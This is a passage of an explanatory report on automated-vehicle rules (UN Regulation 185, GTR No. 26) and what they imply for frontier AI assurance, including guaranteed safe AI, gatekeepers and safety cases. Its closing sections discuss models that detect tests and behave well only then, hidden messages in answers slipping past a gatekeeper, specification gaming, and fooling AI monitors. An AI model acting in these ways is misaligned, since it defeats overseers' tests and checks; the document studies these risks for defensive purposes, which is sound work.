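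| | GTR No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1998 | 1958 |
| Examples of members | United States, China, Canada | EU, Japan, South Korea |
| After the vote | Established, and each country then considers national rules | A draft until the period for objections ends |
| Effect on makers | None until a country writes it into its own law | Binding where a country applies it, with approvals recognised by the others |

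The treaty notice for Regulation 185 (United Nations, 2026) still calls it a draft and gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. This timetable does not match UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which expected entry into force in about a month.

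The vote was enough to establish the GTR. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is then expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the text into national law. A country that decides against this gives WP.29 its reasons in writing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China has already based a national regulation on the draft and added more detailed provisions.

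### What the new rules require

The system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. It must also obey traffic rules, avoid causing collisions and bring the vehicle to a safe state when it can no longer drive. Most of the maker's duties concern how it shows this:

| Subject | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run processes, which the authority audits, for managing safety over the system's whole life |
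| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the test environments are credible |
| Safety case | Set out claims, arguments and evidence that the system meets the requirements |
| In-service reporting | Monitor vehicles after sale and report safety-related events |
| Data storage | Record safety-relevant data, such as when the system was switched on and off |

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts rely more on management, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). Regulation 157 had set one limit for every cut-in. Under the new rules, a maker has to argue which cut-ins its system should handle safely and show that it does. UL 4600, a voluntary standard, had taken a similar approach, but under the new rules the safety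 case goes to a public authority, which can refuse approval.

#### Choosing the human driver

The rules do not specify how well a competent and careful driver drives. Under proposed wording for the official guidance, this driver is a general concept, and manufacturers would be asked to explain how they apply it. They could start from a reference driver or from a description of good behaviour, and "no single approach is presumed better", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

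The choice of benchmark can decide the result. In the cut-in at 13 m, a maker could call the crash unpreventable if it used the model driver from Regulation 157, but would have to count it as a failure if it used the formula from the same regulation. Under the guidance, makers should select and process their data on human drivers appropriately, but an authority would still have to recognise when a maker had picked the more convenient benchmark.

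The drafters also faced the old problem of specifying what a car must recognise. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users". The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether the car would then have to respond to insects. GRVA postponed the question, with only a month left before the vote.

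#### Credible tests and reports from the road

The demand for credible test environments matters most for simulation. Suppose a simulated car needs 12 m to avoid a vehicle that cuts in, but the real car needs 14 m. At a gap of 13 m, the simulated car avoids a crash that the real car would not. The maker therefore has to compare the simulation with measurements from real vehicles. If the system uses a neural detector, the detector also has to make the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones, which is harder to check than a braking distance.

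A proposal from the engineering society SAE, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would apply when an automated driving system is involved in a collision during testing. The system's maker would have to analyze the root cause and provide evidence that it has dealt with any cause the system contributed. A maker can do this for a programmed rule, such as the one Uber used to discard an object's past positions. If the fault lies in a neural component, the maker may be able to show that a retrained network now handles the same scene but be unable to explain why the old one failed.

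After a vehicle is sold, its maker must notify authorities quickly of critical events and report wider trends periodically. The European Commission has tested simple indicators that might give warning before a crash, using American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to check how well each one separates crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. These indicators could help an authority notice that a fleet is driving more riskily, but like the RSS rules, they work only for road users that the car has detected.

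### No duty to prove, and little on AI

The main duties in the June 2026 rules do not include formal specification or formal verification. Makers can include a proof as evidence in the safety case, as they can under UL 4600. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, wrote the most detailed public criticism of the draft GTR. In 22 pages, it objects to requirements for documentation, audits and even the tracking of employees' qualifications, but does not mention proofs. Since it objected to so much, it would probably have objected to a duty to prove properties of a neural network if the draft had included one.

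The rules at least mention AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a "clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence" that CLEPA and OICA submitted on the draft GTR in December 2025, a month before GRVA approved the drafts. But after the vote, regulators were still discussing whether AI needed specific requirements, which suggests that the adopted texts contain few.

Japan raised the question for end-to-end systems in October 2026. It listed their advantages, such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps, but also noted that it is hard to see how they decide, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed that regulators first identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the rules.

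The Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" the same month. A manufacturer would have to show that it has sound processes for data, model development, verification, changes and monitoring. According to the same GlobalAutoRegs listing, authorities would not need a separate test procedure for each AI product or a new approval for each model update. This would make frequent retraining much easier, but regulators would rely more on auditing the company, and a company with sound processes can still train a detector that misses construction workers.

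### Objections in the United States

NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft GTR in January 2026. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation urged the United States to vote for the GTR, but argued that much of it could not become a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. American law requires such a standard to be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a vehicle complies.

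The Alliance's main example was the competent and careful driver. The draft gives no baseline for this driver and no method for showing equivalence, and NHTSA had acknowledged in 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist". Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that usually wants stricter rules than carmakers do, agreed that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria, so the gap is probably real.

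The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also objected to the GTR draft's rule that the system "shall not cause collisions". It argued that no system can guarantee this, because sensors can be obscured and vehicles need distance to stop. It preferred a duty to avoid unreasonable risk. RSS defines a similar rule precisely, but it relies on assumptions that the GTR draft omits.

The two groups disagreed about who should check the safety case. Consumer Reports feared that without independent assessment, the safety case would become a documentation exercise in which the maker alone decides whether the vehicle is safe enough. The Alliance wanted to allow in-house reviewers. It described review before deployment as a form of type approval, which NHTSA has no legal power to carry out, and claimed that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisages.

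If that claim is right, it is also a problem for Regulation 185. Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals, so a weak review in one country could allow a vehicle onto the roads of all of them.

Reporting caused another dispute. The Alliance complained that a threshold based on "medical attention" could include somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Consumer Reports wanted more information, including the miles driven with the system active, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

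Consumer Reports also presented a December 2024 survey in which 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. Another 20% somewhat supported it. Such a test would be closer to a traditional pass mark than anything in the GTR. Its designers would have to decide which people and objects to include. Makers could also train their networks for the test, which is why the International Transport Forum recommends updating and randomising test scenarios.

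The United States supported the GTR but has not turned it into binding rules. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA instead opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety management, the safety case and testing. Comments are due by 31 July 2027.

### Amendments until 2029

WP.29's members are already preparing to change the new rules. GRVA adopted terms for a second phase of work in September 2026, and the drafting group has asked for authority to amend both texts. The group expects at least two rounds, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

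Some of the work is correcting Regulation 185 itself. The UK found that some of its requirements had no matching assessment provisions and some assessment provisions had no matching requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The official guidance is also unfinished. WP.29 received a version in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). If Regulation 185 enters into force on schedule, authorities will have to start judging safety cases about two months before they have agreed guidance on what a competent and careful driver is.

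## What the car history implies for frontier AI assurance

Formal proof and safety cases have both reappeared in proposals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. These models answer questions from the public, write software and work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Unlike a car's pedestrian detector, they have no single purpose from which engineers could derive a specification.

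### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none is left. It calls for developers of the riskiest systems to give a quantitative safety guarantee. It cites bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett helped write the paper. Seshia had proposed specifying the whole car instead of its neural network, and Barrett had helped develop Reluplex.

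Their guarantee has three parts, which also fit Mobileye's rule for following distance:

| Part | What it does | Equivalent in RSS |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings | Equations of motion, with limits on how hard each car brakes |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The rear car never hits the front car |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right | The proof by induction |

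The comparison with RSS is an inference, but Dalrymple and colleagues also use cars as an example, and they repeat Seshia's argument for specifying the whole car. They would give the car a ranked set of rules and model the road users, weather and other conditions it may meet. Monitors would check whether the car is still within its operational design domain. If the car left that domain, a backup system would follow a smaller set of core rules.

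Each part can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 (level 1 is occasional testing, and level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read). They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. At that level, a tester can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains untested. A "guarantee" can therefore be either a proof that harm is impossible or an upper limit on its probability.

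Specifications range from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. At level 4, engineers write a logical formula and use a trained network to define some of its terms. For example, they could write "detect every pedestrian" as a formula and use a network to define *Pedestrian*. But a proof would apply to whatever the network classifies as a pedestrian, so the grounding problem that Salay and Czarnecki described would remain.

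The proof also depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system proved safe for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step per second and ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 99.6% after an hour and about 92% after a day. The true probability may be higher, because an error in the model does not always cause harm. But the guarantee weakens with time, which favours short guarantees that the system has to renew, like the ones UnCoVerCPS used for each manoeuvre.

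### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, treats self-driving cars as the best available test of claims about formal verification, because they rely on AI, put lives at risk and have attracted heavy investment. Yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Dickson expects guarantees to cover only rough approximations of the physical world, and only over short periods.

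Dickson's other example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in its onboard software would not cause that software to fail. But according to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. The proof did not cover other risks, such as a defective transistor or the landing.

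*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. It need not predict a machine's exact temperature if it can correctly state that the machine will stay below 50 degrees. SPOT, the tool from Munich, similarly predicted the area other cars could occupy instead of their exact positions, but it had to assume that drivers obey certain rules to keep that area small enough. A model of what people might do with a chatbot's answers would be harder to narrow, because people's actions have no equivalent of a car's maximum acceleration.

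Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, so the proposal moves the problem without solving it. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers study the threats directly. Verification tools also can't usefully handle networks as large as even a small language model, which has a few billion parameters. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition has 138 million.

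Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, largely accepts the point about size for current language models. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he proposes leaving the model unverified and putting a "gatekeeper" between it and the world. The model would have to supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper would block any action whose proof failed. Checking a proof takes little computation, though finding one may be hard. UnCoVerCPS divided the work in a similar way, except that its checker did the calculation itself. In both designs, the checker depends on a correct world model.

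The argument over DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the choice of specification. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating it and a whole human body for years. Omohundro suggests that a safety board could instead approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make nothing else. Engineers can formalise this rule without knowing what makes a sequence dangerous. It resembles replacing "pedestrian" with "obstacle" in a car's specification, and it has a similar drawback, because the machine would refuse even harmless new sequences until the board approved them.

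Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. The approach suits systems that scientists already understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite such closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but cite the dangers of powerful AI when they argue that guarantees are needed. The complaint is fair for frontier models, since people use them largely through natural language. It is weaker if the aim is to protect particular systems from those models.

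### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed these ideas with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. ARIA originally wanted to demonstrate guarantees in safety-critical industries and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

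The programme has since narrowed that aim. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped a planned effort to develop specialised AI for the programme because it expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the effort's £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

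In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers "has become less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, for example by securing the software people already depend on. ARIA has given £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

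UnCoVerCPS made a similar change when Bosch used the project's method to write tests instead of verifying manoeuvres on the road. In both cases, the researchers found a use for their methods that was easier to put into practice than the original plan. But ARIA's new targets are better suited to proof than a general model is, because engineers can specify much of what secure software must never do.

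### Cheap proofs and missing specifications

Formal proof took a great deal of expert labour in projects such as seL4, a fully verified core for an operating system, but AI can now do more of that work. In 2025 Ammann reported that language models' success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematics problems up to olympiad level, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In 2026 Ammann wrote that frontier AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected when it planned the programme.

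Each benchmark problem comes with a formal statement, so a computer can check every step towards a known goal. Carmakers have no such statement for a pedestrian detector, and making proofs easier to produce does not provide a definition of a pedestrian or of harmful advice.

Cheap proof does help with components that engineers can already specify. A supplier of braking software could reconsider the old objection that a proof costs too much. For frontier AI, one candidate is the control that stops a model. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. With H(t) for an order to halt at time t, and O(t′) for output at time t′, a specification could read:

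∀t [ H(t) → ∀t′ ( t′ > t + 35 → ¬O(t′) ) ]

This formula doesn't require anyone to define good behaviour. But it forbids the job from ever restarting, even after engineers have fixed the problem. A tool could prove that the software meets this requirement without revealing that the requirement is wrong. The formula also doesn't specify who should give the order, or when.

Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs grow, and wants tools that help people audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the braking rule, it might show engineers a car that brakes all the time, which they would readily reject. People will find it harder to judge examples of "harmful" advice, because they disagree about what counts as harmful.

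A specification must also be hard for the system it constrains to exploit. If developers replace "harm" with something measurable, a system that optimises for the measurement may find ways to satisfy it while still causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore think that specifications for systems with strong planning abilities need to be highly accurate. Better provers do not remove this requirement, and independent review becomes more important when an AI writes both the specification and the proof.

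AI can also help build the world model, but a learned world model raises the same doubts as a learned detector. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey citing 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that such a model is safe. The model's errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself.

### Safety cases and outside auditors

AI developers have also started to borrow the safety case. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

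OpenAI wants the documentation much earlier than car rules require it. A carmaker's safety case can focus on how the car behaves on the road, because an unfinished pedestrian detector in a data centre can't hurt anyone. But a model that can use computers may do damage while still in training.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided its safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

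The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has worked on templates for safety cases. One kind of argument in a safety case is that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. This can be easier to support than a claim about the model's intentions, but it doesn't hold for a later model that has the ability.

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. This arrangement resembles an indicative reference to a standard. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

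The White House accord of September 2026 relies on companies' own promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies had agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have now set dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
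|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline, and they may start a month before the companies have minimum standards to be audited against. Car assessors can at least use ISO 26262 or UL 4600, although ZVEI found that they have no established qualification either. OpenAI supports California bills on standards for AI auditors and on independent safety assessments.

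### Which car practices transfer

Some comparisons between cars and frontier AI come from the AI literature, and others are inferences from the car history:

| Car practice | Use for frontier AI | Origin of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity levels | Transfers, but by a model's abilities instead of each hazard | Dalrymple and colleagues; the difference is an inference |
| Safety case | Transfers, but must also cover training | OpenAI; the contrast with cars is an inference |
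| Runtime checker | Transfers, but must withstand attempts to get around it | Dalrymple and colleagues; the change is an inference |
| Operational design domain | Needs artificial limits on what the model can do | Inference |
| Failure-free test driving | Works for frequent, limited harms but fails for catastrophes | Inference |
| Scenario tests | Need evidence that the model behaves the same outside them | Dalrymple and colleagues |
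| Type approval | Has no equivalent in the White House accord | Inference |

#### Limits on use

SMIRK's operational design domain was a country road in daylight with at most one pedestrian. A chatbot's users can ask about anything, and some deliberately look for requests that make it fail. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

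Developers can narrow an agent's domain by restricting what it may do. For example, they could let it edit one software project but give it no network access or means of payment. Engineers can specify such permissions exactly and may be able to prove that the surrounding software enforces them. The agent could still write harmful code inside the project, so the limits reduce the possible hazards but don't show that its work is safe.

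#### Statistics and catastrophes

The statistical method from SOTIF also works for a frontier model if the harm is limited and common enough to count. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives a certain kind of bad answer less than once in a billion conversations, a developer needs about three billion conversations without such an answer. At 100 million conversations a day, this would take a month. Reviewers would also have to recognise every bad answer.

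The method does not work for catastrophes, because the test would expose the public and a single failure could be the catastrophe it was meant to rule out. Developers can learn from near misses, as Betschinske and colleagues suggested for cars, and OpenAI's guidelines include investigating incidents of misalignment. But car researchers could compare their estimates with actual accident rates. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so the link between small incidents and very large ones would remain an assumption.

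Conditions can also change after the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may drive more aggressively around automated cars once they get used to them, which would make earlier mileage figures less reliable. Users and attackers can adapt to a chatbot much faster, and its developer may replace the model before the evidence is complete.

#### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a road or a car's pedestrian detector, a frontier model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testing cannot easily rule this out. A model that behaved well only in tests could pass any number of them, so the limit on its failure rate calculated from those tests would not be valid in deployment.

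Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and measurements on ordinary roads helped expose the cheating. Evidence from real use is similarly valuable for AI, but developers must consider whether a model can detect that monitoring too.

A gatekeeper has an advantage here because it checks every action while the system is in use, whatever the model's reasons for proposing it. But a correct answer could contain a hidden message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the *only* correct one, so that the model could choose only whether to answer. That could work for a mathematical problem, but many useful tasks, such as writing a program, have countless correct answers. For those, Ammann suggests limiting how much choice the model has.

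#### Independent checks

Car engineers use different types of sensors so that one can catch another's mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an equivalent for AI, with several models checking for malicious inputs. If two monitors each miss one attack in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But if they use the same underlying model, and the second misses half of what the first misses, both will miss one in 2,000. The factor k in Mobileye's sensor calculation accounts for the same weakness. With AI monitors, an attacker can also search for inputs that fool both.

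#### Approval and enforcement

Under UN Regulation 185, an authority will be able to refuse approval if a manufacturer's safety case is inadequate. The White House accord is voluntary. Lack of advance approval is not unusual in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles. But NHTSA can test a car after sale and order a recall, and none of the accord's dated commitments gives a public body comparable powers over AI models.

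The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and OpenAI says it wants to work with Congress on mandatory rules. Tegmark goes further in *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that AI with general human-level abilities should be illegal unless, like drugs, it has at least a quantitative limit on its risk.

Someone would then have to choose the limit. The European Commission was able to suggest one death per 10 million hours for automated vehicles because human driving provides a basis for comparison. A general-purpose model does too many things to have a single human equivalent, so legislators would need separate limits for different harms. For the rarest harms, they would have no past record on which to base a limit.
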